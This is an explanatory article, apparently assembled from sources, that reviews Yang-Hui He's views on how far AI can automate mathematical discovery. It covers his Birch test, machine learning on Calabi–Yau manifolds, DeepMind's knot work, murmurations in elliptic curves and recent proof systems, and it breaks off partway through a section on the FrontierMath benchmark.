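# Yang-Hui He on how far AI will automate mathematical discovery

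## Who is Yang-Hui He, and how does he think mathematics is discovered?

Yang-Hui He is a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences who uses machine learning to search for structure in pure mathematics. He spent years on string theory, which describes matter and gravity as the vibrations of tiny strings, and in 2017 he began training neural networks on the catalogues of geometric shapes that string theorists had compiled. In Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, an interview from after the summer of 2025, he recalled that he learned machine learning from an online course and did not expect much from his first attempt. It went well enough that he has since asked people across the branches of mathematics whether they have data. His institute's profile page, *Yang-Hui He*, places his work between geometry, number theory and string theory.

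His views on AI grew out of these experiments. They also rest on the claim that mathematicians find results in one way and write them up in another.

### A neural network and 7,890 shapes

String theory needs ten dimensions, but we observe only four. Physicists usually suppose that the other six are curled up too small to notice. Calabi–Yau manifolds are a much-studied class of six-dimensional shapes that these extra dimensions could form. A manifold's topology, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending, helps determine which particles the theory predicts. Two whole numbers, the Hodge numbers h11 and h21, describe much of this topology. They loosely count the independent ways to change the manifold's size and shape, respectively.

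The simplest of these manifolds are the solutions of polynomial equations, and a grid of integers records the degrees of those equations. Each row stands for a space whose coordinates the equations use, and each column stands for one equation. Each entry is the degree of that column's equation in that row's coordinates. A single equation of degree five gives a grid with one entry, 5. The grid for the Tian–Yau manifold has two rows, 3, 0, 1 and 0, 3, 1.

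The textbook method for computing the Hodge numbers from the grid is slow. Geometers call it sequence chasing. They connect the unknown quantity to known ones through long chains of maps, then work out what each map preserves and what it destroys, as Jejjala and Mayorga Peña (2026) describe in *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification*.

In *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017), He skipped all of this. He padded each of the 7,890 grids in the complete list with zeros to 12 rows by 15 columns, and trained a small five-layer neural network to output h11. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the outputs match known answers. After eight minutes of training on the whole list, the network got all but seven manifolds right, or 99.91%. This tested only recall, because the training data included every answer. He then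 trained the network on a random 4,000 manifolds and tested it on all 7,890. It made 184 errors, a score of 97.7%.

The second test still mixes recall with prediction, because the network had trained on about half of the manifolds in the check. A year later, He and three co-authors returned to the problem in *Machine Learning CICY Threefolds* (Bull, He and colleagues, 2018). They put the earlier network's overall score at 77% after training on 5,000 manifolds, which does not agree with the 97.7% in the 2017 text. They reasoned that if the network had learned its 5,000 training cases perfectly, all 1,808 errors fell on the remaining 2,890, so its accuracy on unseen manifolds was about 37%. Their improved networks reached 81% with the same amount of training data and 88% at best. Erbin and Finotello (2020), in *Machine learning for complete intersection Calabi-Yau manifolds*, point out that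 linear regression does better than 37%. So the 2017 paper matters more for its proposal than for its measurements, and good evidence that a network can predict these numbers came later.

Much of that evidence comes from a second paper by the same pair, *Inception Neural Network for Complete Intersection Calabi-Yau 3-folds* (2020). Their network scored 97.6% on unseen manifolds after training on 30% of the list, and 98.7% after training on 80%. A good part of the gain comes from the network's design. It scans the grid by whole rows and whole columns, each of which represents one space or one equation. Accuracy dropped when they replaced these scans with the small square patches that image-recognition software uses on photographs. He likes to compare calculation in geometry to image processing, though he warned in 2017 that the coloured pictures of his grids were only for visualisation, and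 that flattening a grid into a long list of numbers worked just as well. The comparison fairly describes the attitude of looking at the whole thing and guessing the answer, but it is a poor guide to building the network.

He wrote in 2024 that later work had pushed the accuracy above 99.9%. For this he cites Erbin and Finotello's first paper, which reports about 99% for h11, or nearly 100% on a tidied list where h11 almost always equals the number of rows. It reports only about 50% for h21, but a simple formula gives the difference between the two Hodge numbers, so in practice one of them is enough. Jejjala and Mayorga Peña's review does give a score of 99.90% for h11, but on a different list, of 921,497 eight-dimensional manifolds, where the same approach scored 87.34% on the hardest of the four Hodge numbers.

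### Bottom-up, meta-mathematics, top-down

By 2024, He had a general scheme that covered such experiments. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) sorts mathematical work, and the AI that might help with it, into three directions, whose names He borrows loosely from philosophy.

Bottom-up mathematics builds proofs step by step from axioms and definitions. Yang-Hui He's main example is *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from pure logic and reached 1 + 1 = 2 on page 362. The modern version of that project is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Formalisation is the work of rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language.

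Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows why this takes effort. If you had a complete list of primes, you could multiply them all together and add 1. Some prime must divide the result, but it cannot be on your list, because then it would also divide 1. A human reader would accept this argument, but Lean also requires proofs that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor and that a number which divides two others divides their difference. Lean's main library, Mathlib, stores facts like these so that nobody has to prove them again. Lean gives the user near certainty that a proof is correct, but it does not assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

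In his essay *Mathematics* (November 2025), He saw the main obstacle on this side as engineering. Mathlib held millions of lines, while reliable language models typically needed billions to train on. He hoped for software that would automatically translate the whole journal literature into Lean, and noted that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof already had Lean at its core. The supply of formal mathematics was already growing fast. The slides for his seminar talk *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery* (2026) list a project that produced 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks.

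Meta-mathematics, in He's usage, treats the mathematical literature as language that a model can learn from. A language model trains on large amounts of text until it can predict and produce similar text, including proofs and computer code. He, Vishnu Jejjala and Brent Nelson tried a primitive version in 2018 with Word2Vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They trained it only on the titles of physics papers. It produced word sums that would make sense to a string theorist, such as "string theory + Calabi–Yau = M-theory + G2". The titles alone were also enough to tell the sub-fields of theoretical physics apart, though this did not work with titles from viXra, a repository of fringe papers.

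Present-day models do far more, and He's favourite example is a literature search. A colleague had a question about the monster group, an enormous algebraic object, and the question was so technical that the experts had no ready answer. He told Scientific American that a language model led them to a theorem deep in an old treatise, which ordinary searching would never have found. He calls this kind of help "proof by vibe". A model trained on the literature may well suggest the right argument, but a person or Lean still has to check it.

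In the 2025 essay, He says that bottom-up mathematics finds proofs and top-down mathematics finds interesting problems. Top-down work uses intuition, experience and patterns in data to arrive at problems and conjectures (precise statements that are believed but not yet proved). He thinks most discovery starts this way and that readers of journals rarely see it. "In many ways, our papers are written backwards," He wrote in 2024. Researchers doodle, try expressions and make mistakes until something sensible comes out, then go back and lay down definitions, theorems and derivations in logical order, so the printed result looks bottom-up. He gives good historical examples. Newton and Euler manipulated the formulas of calculus long before anyone had a proper theory of convergence, and before the modern definition of a group existed, Galois showed that no general formula of the familiar kind solves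 equations of degree five.

### Gauss's table and the Cambridge plots

Two examples carry most of the weight in his argument for the top-down side. The first is Carl Friedrich Gauss, who at sixteen looked at how many primes there are up to a given number x, a quantity written π(x). He used the tables of his day, extended them by hand, and guessed that π(x) grows like x/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 25 primes up to 100, for instance, and the formula gives about 22. Up to a million there are 78,498, and the formula gives about 72,400. The ratio creeps towards 1, and the guess is that it gets as close to 1 as you like. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved this in 1896, with tools from complex analysis that did not exist when Gauss made his guess. (He writes of a wait of some fifty years. It was nearer a hundred.)

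The second is the work of Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2 that set a square equal to a cubic. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and a number called the rank measures how many independent infinite families there are. The rank is hard to find, but it is much easier to count solutions in clock arithmetic, which keeps only remainders after division by a prime. In the 1960s Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used an early computer to do this for many curves and plotted the counts against the rank. The plots suggested a law about the curve's L-function, which combines the counts for all primes into a single function. The L-function should be zero at the point s = 1 exactly when the rank is above zero, and the higher the rank, the flatter the function should be near that point. This is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture,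 which became one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

Both stories are successes picked with hindsight, and tables can mislead. In every table of primes computed so far, π(x) stays below a refined version of Gauss's estimate, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. Yang-Hui He would not dispute that tables can mislead, since he insists that every statement must eventually be proved rigorously, but his claim is about where the statements come from.

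The method is promising for machines because of the quality of the data. Unlike a physicist's measurements, a table of knots or elliptic curves has no error bars, and a computer can usually extend it with little computation. He calls such tables Platonic data, a term he takes from the physicist Michael Douglas, and estimates that about a terabyte of it is free online.

### Three sequences of zeros and ones

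He has a small demonstration of what a learning program does with data of this kind, and he has tried it on many audiences. Look at the start of three sequences and say what comes next:

- 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … has a 1 for every multiple of 3.
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … runs through the odd numbers from 3 and has a 1 for every prime.
- 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … has a 1 for every number with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and gets a 0.

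People recognize the pattern in the first sequence at once and usually give up on the others. To test a machine, He slides a window along each sequence, giving the program 100 consecutive terms from which to predict the next. He takes 50,000 such examples, keeps some back for testing, and runs several standard classifiers, which all perform about equally. He reports a score of 1.0 for multiples of 3, 0.8 for primes, and 0.5, the same as random guessing, for the parity of the number of prime factors.

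A score of 0.8 would mean little on an unbalanced set of examples. Most odd numbers are not prime, so a program that always answered "not prime" would be right about 81% of the time up to 100,000. He therefore balances the examples so that both answers are equally common. In 2024 he thought the program might be finding some version of the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of striking out the multiples of each prime in turn. A rough calculation supports this but makes the result less impressive. On a balanced set of odd numbers up to 100,000, the rule "prime unless 3 or 5 divides it" is right about 79% of the time. The classifiers could therefore have reached their score by learning two short repeating patterns, like those they mastered in the first sequence, and nothing deeper about primes.

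The coin-flip score on the third sequence means that these classifiers found nothing useful in the previous 100 terms. The sequence still has a pattern, and a few lines of code that factorise each number will print it without a mistake. He remarked in 2024 that an algorithm that beat chance on this sequence might open a new approach to the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about how the primes are distributed. Even the perfect score doesn't prove anything about terms beyond those tested.

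A network's success also depends a good deal on how the question is posed. In 2017 He gave a network the position of each prime in the list and asked for the prime itself, and it got 5 of the first 5,000 right. Networks do far better on the window version of the question, which uses the same primes. In these experiments a person chose the representation, which is still a mathematical decision.

### Why a good prediction is not enough

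He expects AI to help most with finding patterns because he thinks its advantage over people is surest there. In his 2026 slides, he wonders whether this is its only sure advantage. The advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Gauss had one curve to look at, which a sixteen-year-old could plot with a pen. Each of He's padded Calabi–Yau grids has 180 entries, so the 7,890 grids are points in 180 dimensions, and nobody can plot them and spot the trend by eye.

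But he does not think a correct answer is enough. The 2024 article opens with an eye doctor whose old mentor could pick out a diseased eye at a glance from a wall of images, but could not say how. He argues that this is good enough in medicine, where the aim is to cure the patient, but a theorist aims to understand. A black box that is right 99% of the time leaves the theorist in roughly the position of the mentor's trainee, with an answer but no explanation. He holds his own research to the same standard. The Calabi–Yau networks suggest some unknown shortcut past sequence chasing, but nobody can extract a formula from them, so they fail the Birch test, the standard he and colleagues set for discoveries by AI.

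Sometimes people can get the formula out. Jejjala and Mayorga Peña describe a study of another family of Calabi–Yau manifolds, which geometers build from polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and polyhedra. The researchers gave a network only four numbers for each manifold: how many whole-number points lie in the polytope Δ, in its dual Δ°, and in copies of each at twice the size. From these the network predicted the Euler number χ, a topological quantity equal to twice the difference of the Hodge numbers, with about 97% accuracy. That suggested the four counts might be all one needs. So the researchers fitted simple linear formulas to a sample of 200,000 polytopes and their mirrors, and found one that was exact:

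½χ = 9(l(Δ°) − l(Δ)) + l(2Δ) − l(2Δ°)

where l counts the points. They then proved it for every polytope of the kind. Anyone can now get χ by counting points, with no network at all, and can read in the proof why the counting works.

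## What counts for him as a discovery by AI, and does DeepMind's knot work qualify?

Yang-Hui He counts something as a discovery by AI only if it passes the Birch test, and in November 2026 he wrote that no major conjecture raised by AI had passed. Google DeepMind's 2021 knot work came close, but in his view it falls short because the people who found the result also proved it. A better reason to fail it is that people did most of the finding.

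The test dates from autumn 2023, when He helped to run a programme on black holes and number theory at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. The participants watched a recorded talk by Bryan Birch, whose computer plots had led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. They assumed that ChatGPT had already passed the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be mistaken for a person, and wanted a harder test. He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that they proposed this one half-jokingly. He and Mikhail Burtsev, an AI researcher at his institute, published it in *Nature* in January 2024.

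A discovery has to be automatic (A), interpretable (I) and non-trivial (N). He spelled out the conditions one way in his 2024 article, and He put them differently in the essay of November 2025:

| | 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | AI makes the discovery by spotting patterns, without any human intervention | People may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm |
| Interpretable | The statement is precise, and a mathematician could not tell it from a colleague's | The statement means something to a human expert |
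| Non-trivial | Experts will work on it | It matters to the scientific community |

A result could fail the 2024 wording of the last condition and pass the 2025 one, because a theorem can matter a great deal after everyone has stopped working on it. It is hard to see what could meet the new wording of the first condition, since somebody always writes the algorithm. In a footnote, He acknowledges that some people think the test is impossible to pass, and cites a 2025 paper by Kharen Musaelian on why an AI mathematician cannot be both autonomous and useful.

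By 2024 he had already rejected many results. The Calabi–Yau networks failed on interpretability. So did a program that learned to separate "simple" finite groups from the rest by their multiplication tables, because the boundary it drew was too complicated to write down and shifted whenever he and his co-author added more groups. He rejected the Ramanujan Machine, which proposes formulas for famous constants, for failing on non-triviality. He also rejected DeepMind's faster method for multiplying matrices, which human researchers soon beat.

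### What the network saw in the knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two loops are the same knot if you can deform one into the other without cutting it or passing it through itself. To tell knots apart, mathematicians compute invariants, quantities that don't depend on how you draw the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a link between two kinds of invariant from very different branches of mathematics.

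One was the signature, σ, which comes from algebra. It is a whole number, and for a knot it is always even. Any surface that extends into four-dimensional space and has the knot as its edge must have at least |σ|/2 handles.

The others came from hyperbolic geometry, the curved geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. For most knots, the space around the knot has exactly one complete geometry of this kind with finite volume, so the volume and anything else you can measure there are invariants. Two of these measurements describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is a torus, which becomes a parallelogram if you cut it open and lay it flat. One side, λ, goes once along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around it. λ is an ordinary length, while μ is a complex number that gives both a length and a direction.

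The mathematicians on the team suspected that the geometry could predict the signature, but they had no formula. They assembled about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones drawn with 80 crossings. They then trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 units, to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2, the smallest possible error.

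To find out what the network was using, they turned to saliency analysis. You nudge one input slightly and see how much the network's error changes. Averaged over all the knots, this gives each input *i* a score:

rᵢ = (1/|X|) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where X is the set of knots, L the error and xᵢ the input. Three inputs stood out: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network with only these three did as well as the first.

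People did the rest of the work. They combined the three numbers into one, the natural slope, defined as Re(λ/μ), which measures how far the parallelogram leans away from a rectangle. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. A straight-line fit on the slope alone also scored 78%, so the slope contained everything the network had learned. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot has signature 0 and slope 1.83. The knot catalogued as 12a52 has signature −8 and slope −18.61, half of which is about −9.3.

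### A false conjecture and its repair

The fit is not exact, so the mathematicians needed a limit on the error. Their first guess was that the error grows at most in proportion to the volume:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂ and every hyperbolic knot K. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The team built about 36,000 knots from braids of a special form, chosen to break the conjecture, and some of them did.

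One family of knots shows why. Davies and colleagues show that adding q full twists to three strands running in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q, but changes twice the signature by only about −8q. The gap therefore grows by about 1 with each full twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added. So no choice of constants makes the inequality hold for the whole family.

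The repair brings in another measurement, the injectivity radius. This is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest spot outside the tube without running into itself. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space, which makes the radius small. The theorem they proved is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Their data show that c must be at least 0.234, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough. The proof needed a new way to build a surface with the knot as its edge. As a by-product, they got what seems to be the first lower limit based on hyperbolic geometry alone for those four-dimensional surfaces.

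The *Nature* paper has a second result, in representation theory, the study of symmetry. According to a roughly forty-year-old conjecture, a certain graph determines a certain polynomial, but the graphs can have 362,880 nodes and mathematicians have little intuition for them. Saliency analysis highlighted a type of edge that the mathematicians had not expected to matter. This led them to a formula that gives the polynomial when the graph is cut up in one particular way. They then conjectured that every cut of that general type works, which would settle the old conjecture for symmetric groups. They checked the new conjecture on about three million cases but did not prove it.

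### Why should a quick proof count against it?

Yang-Hui He has given much the same verdict on the knots for two years. In 2024 he put them in a group of results that were "either readily proven" or not influential enough. In September 2025 he told a panel that the work passed on A and I but failed on N "because they were able to prove it", as Benjamin Skuse reported in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?*. He failed it on N again in his slides of January 2026, and He gave the same reason that November. (The 2025 essay refers to "the Jones polynomial formula" as one of three near misses. The reference there is to the *Nature* paper, where the knot theorem concerns the signature and the Jones polynomial comes up only as background.)

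This is a poor reason. How quickly a conjecture is proved depends on who is working on it, and this team included specialists in exactly this kind of geometry. If they had published the conjecture but withheld the proof, other topologists could have worked on it and the result would have done better on the test. The 2025 wording requires significance, and a new link between two branches of knot theory seems to meet that requirement. He's objection also doesn't apply to the second half of the paper, because the conjecture about cutting up graphs was still unproved when the paper appeared.

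The rule is at least checkable. If strangers spend years on a statement, they evidently think it is worth the time, and no committee has to rule on its importance. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts AI-suggested results that people could check or prove fairly quickly with a pattern whose meaning they are still working out. The rule is a sensible rough sign of depth, but it will get worse as machines get better at proving things, since a deep conjecture that an AI system proved in an afternoon would count as trivial.

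In *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, Das (2026) proposes replacing this judgement with a number. Das applied the Birch test to machine-made conjectures about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and noted that non-triviality still depends on human evaluation. The proposed method turns each statement into a point in space and measures its distance from a cluster of known conjectures, allowing for the cluster's shape. Das suggests this distance could also help flag incorrect statements. The distance seems to measure how unusual a statement is, which is different from how much it matters.

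### Eleven steps, two of them by machine

It is odder that He passed the knot work on automaticity. Soon after the work appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis broke it into eleven steps. His *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) finds machine learning in just two of them, the one that showed the signature was predictable and the one that picked out the three inputs. Mathematicians chose the dozen measurements, thought of the slope and guessed the inequality. They then came to doubt the inequality, disproved it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. Davies and colleagues were open about this, writing that they wanted to guide the intuition of experts rather than have a machine generate conjectures directly. The work clearly fails a test under which people may not even choose the data.

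Davis also thinks that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because only three of the twelve inputs mattered and the final relation is simple. That may be so, but the relation is simple only once you have the slope. It is not linear in the raw inputs, and nobody had noticed it even though the field is heavily studied. The network's contribution was small, but it helped the mathematicians decide where to look.

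He has not explained why he gave the knot work a pass on automaticity. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, a June 2026 comment in *Nature* by Burtsev, He and colleagues, comes closest to correcting this. They write that AI "helped to narrow down a broad hypothesis" to a single conjecture, which humans then proved. This is close to Davis's account and describes AI as a tool used by experts.

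### Murmurations

He is stricter with his own work. In 2022 he, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov reported a new pattern in elliptic curves. To see it, take a curve E and a prime p, count the solutions in clock arithmetic, add one for a point "at infinity", and call the total #Eₚ. Then compare it with p + 1:

aₚ(E) = p + 1 − #Eₚ

The curve y² + y = x³ − x has 16 solutions for p = 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. A negative value means more solutions than the benchmark. Number theorists expect curves of higher rank to have more solutions. This curve has rank 1, and its running total of aₚ stays below zero for every prime up to 100.

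The four researchers averaged in the other direction. They fixed the prime and took the mean of aₚ over many similar curves, meaning curves whose ranks are all even or all odd and whose conductors lie in the same range. The conductor is a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is. With conductors from 200 to 400 there are 256 even-rank and 190 odd-rank classes of curves, and He and colleagues give averages such as these:

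| Prime | 13 | 37 | 53 | 67 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rank | 0.77 | −0.86 | −1.48 | −1.65 | 0.70 |
| Odd rank | −2.26 | −0.68 | 1.51 | 0.32 | −1.79 |

The odd-rank averages swing back and forth, although one would have expected them to stay negative. With more curves and more primes, the dots form two waves that cross, and the plots look like flocks of starlings, hence the name murmurations. The waves also keep their shape if you move from conductors between 5,000 and 10,000 to those between 10,000 and 20,000 and rescale the axis. The peaks and crossings fall in the same places, even though the two sets have no curves in common.

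A classifier that worked suspiciously well led to this plot. In 2019 He and two co-authors had fed a learning program the coefficients of the curves' equations, which turned out to be useless for predicting the rank. Lee and Oliver thought of using the aₚ instead. A very simple model, which multiplies each aₚ by a weight and adds up the results, could then tell rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961, and rank 1 from rank 2 with a precision of 0.999.

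To find out why, the team used principal component analysis, an old statistical method that finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most. Each curve was a point with 564 coordinates, one for every prime below 4,096. The curves of rank 0 and rank 1 separated along the main direction, although nobody had given the method any ranks. When the researchers plotted how much each prime contributed to that direction, they saw the wave. People wrote down the averages afterwards as a simpler description of the wave. At a workshop in 2023, experts remarked that someone could have spotted the pattern in the data that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had in the 1950s.

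Number theorists took it up quickly. Nina Zubrilina proved a version for modular forms, a wider family of functions that includes those attached to elliptic curves, and published it in *Inventiones mathematicae* in 2025. Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov studied Dirichlet characters, simpler functions used to study primes. Elliptic curves account for only a small fraction of modular forms, so an average over the whole family does not settle the original case. In November 2026, He described the conjecture as still open.

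He therefore considers murmurations interpretable and non-trivial, but not automatic. In 2024 his reason was that people had been "digging under the hood". In September 2025 it was that he and his colleagues had to choose the algorithm. Both reasons also apply to the knot work, where people looked inside the network in much the same way and chose a good deal more than the algorithm.

### Solving a problem that somebody else posed

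In his slides of January 2026, He lists the four closest examples so far. They include the knots, the murmurations, and DeepMind's 2025 search for singularities in the equations of fluid flow, which are points where a solution blows up to infinity. The team was looking for unstable singularities, which ordinary simulations tend to miss because the slightest disturbance destroys them. In He's judgment, the search does not meet his standard of automaticity because experts guided much of it.

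The fourth is Aristotle, the company Harmonic's system, which solved problems 124 and 481 from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Yang-Hui He notes "zero intervention", rates the result as automatic, interpretable and almost non-trivial, and remarks that the AI had raised no conjecture of its own.

That remark has no obvious bearing on non-triviality, since a problem is no easier because someone else posed it. He also seems to require that the question come from the machine, which none of the three letters covers. His slides mention a program that does this, Graffiti, which has been generating conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines) since the late 1980s. Burtsev and colleagues say that some of the patterns it found later proved useful in chemistry. Graffiti does rather well on a loose reading of the three letters, but He leaves it out because he does not count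 it as AI, a term he declined to define in November 2026.

The test is harder to apply to a machine's proof of a famous problem. In the November 2026 article, He considers five AI results from that summer on well-known open problems. He calls them automatic, as interpretable as a theorem can be, and hardly trivial, and adds that he has yet to ask Birch whether they make him happy. Yet each result came with its solution, which is the reason the knot theorem counted as trivial. He may judge an old problem by how long it stood open and a new conjecture by how long it stays open, though he does not say so. He also writes that all five began with mathematicians who cared about the question, and choosing a question is surely human intervention if choosing an algorithm is.

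So a machine could prove a famous conjecture and meet all three of the test's criteria without doing what the test is meant to detect. He more or less accepts this, writing that the heart of the test is, in a way, whether AI can create new problems, new conjectures and new fields. Some of his colleagues think it never will, and he calls himself "more neutral".

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes a broader standard, under which a machine makes a discovery if it solves an open problem or finds a new concept. To judge a concept, one would track how much people go on to use it. A famous proof would count in full. For the knot work, one would track whether topologists keep using the natural slope, but the credit for that concept would go to the mathematicians, since the network only picked out the three numbers from which they made it.

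## How does he rate AI systems that search for and prove results?

Yang-Hui He has praised AI systems that search for and prove results more than he has analysed them. He gives FunSearch one line in a list on his slides, cites AlphaProof mainly for its use of Lean, and offers one sentence of substantive criticism of AlphaEvolve. He says more about the language models he tried to defeat over a weekend in Berkeley in May 2025. His forecasts about proof have grown bolder since 2024, but the results of 2026 came sooner than most of them implied, and in a different way.

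### Programs that compete for a score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, looks for mathematical objects by writing programs that build them. A language model writes many versions of a program, and a computer runs each one and scores what it produces. Most versions are useless, so only those with the highest scores go into the next prompt for the model to vary and combine.

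FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. Among strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, three different strings form a line if their digits in every position are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of these strings that contains no line. The case n = 4 is the card game Set, where you can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without a matching triple. For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Anyone can read the program and check the set, though this does not prove that 512 is the maximum.

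FunSearch still needed a good deal of human work. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of science, explains that the model only had to complete a small function and that a researcher had to supply the template around it. Yang-Hui He lists FunSearch on his slides under "Rapid Progress", next to Meta's language model LLaMA, without comment. FunSearch would presumably fail the Birch test on automaticity, since people chose the problem, the template and the scoring.

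AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works in a similar way on whole programs, which can run to hundreds of lines of Python. Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have obtained any of these results in a few months, but the team took a day or two for each, often in fields they did not know well. The system also did better when their prompts included encouragement like "You can do this", and they don't know why.

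In November 2025 He pointed out that the 67 problems involved finding upper or lower bounds or numerical counterexamples, tasks that suit optimisation and searches through code. This is his most useful comment on any of these systems. If the task is to fit as many points as possible into a grid without making a forbidden triangle, every attempt has a score, and the search can improve it from 50 points to 51. A search has no comparable score to improve when the task is to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes. The caveat does not appear in the *Nature* comment of June 2026, which He wrote with four others, one of them at Google DeepMind. In it, Burtsev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions "in several cases", which understates the result of 23 out of 67.

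A search for a high score can also turn up something that wasn't being scored. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant". A permutation is like one ordering of a deck of cards, and all the orderings can be drawn as a network in which each arrow swaps two cards. The d-invariant loosely measures how complicated the part of the network between two orderings is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and eventually produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group worked out what those lines did and found that the orderings in between formed an enormous higher-dimensional cube. Quanta Magazine quotes another of the five, Geordie Williamson, saying that the structure had been in front of their noses for 50 years. This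 is very close to what He calls top-down discovery, although it was again people who noticed the pattern.

He was harsher about an earlier DeepMind search. The school method for multiplying two 5 × 5 grids of numbers takes 125 multiplications. In October 2022 DeepMind announced a method that takes 96, two fewer than the previous record, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced this to 95 within days. In 2024 He mentioned that they had beaten DeepMind's record while listing results that fail the Birch test on non-triviality. But a result isn't necessarily trivial because someone quickly improves on it. Kauers and Moosbauer were responding to DeepMind's announcement, so the machine's result had at least led people to work on the problem, as the 2024 wording of the test requires.

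### Who won the Olympiad medals?

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate many problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement. It trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which made it better at the next problem. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Lean is a good source of rewards because it rejects arguments that merely sound right.

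The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for Euclidean geometry, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their four solutions earned 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presents this as the joint work of the two systems. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* notes that people first had to translate the problems into formal language.

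In his 2026 slides and in He (2025), *AI-assisted Mathematical Discovery*, He wrongly credits AlphaGeometry 2 with 28 points and a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, then 35 points and a gold in 2025. The 2024 contest had only one geometry problem, worth seven points, so a geometry program could not have scored 28. The 2025 gold belongs to Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's general language model that solved five of the six problems, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The mix-up may come from the title of the AlphaGeometry 2 paper, which He cites in his essay. That title refers to gold-medallist performance, but only in geometry.

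The error obscures a shift from one category in He's own scheme to another. Most of the 2024 points came from bottom-up mathematics, with Lean checking every step. A year later, a model trained on language did better without Lean, which is a success for what He calls meta-mathematics. He comes closer to describing this shift in his November 2025 essay, where he writes that language models can now reach gold by training on the language of earlier solutions.

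He says little else about AlphaProof, and is inconsistent about which systems use Lean. The 2025 slides correctly contrast AlphaProof, which uses Lean, with AlphaGeometry 2, which does not, but the essay says that both have Lean in their core algorithms. DeepMind has since applied the formal approach to research with AlphaProof Nexus, which resolved long-standing open problems on its own and had a computer verify every proof, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

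### A weekend in Berkeley

He has closer experience of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability run by the non-profit Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original version, which had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the test so that no model could have seen the answers. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, which the model submits as a short Python program. A computer can therefore mark the test, but it checks only the answer, so a model can score full points without a proof.

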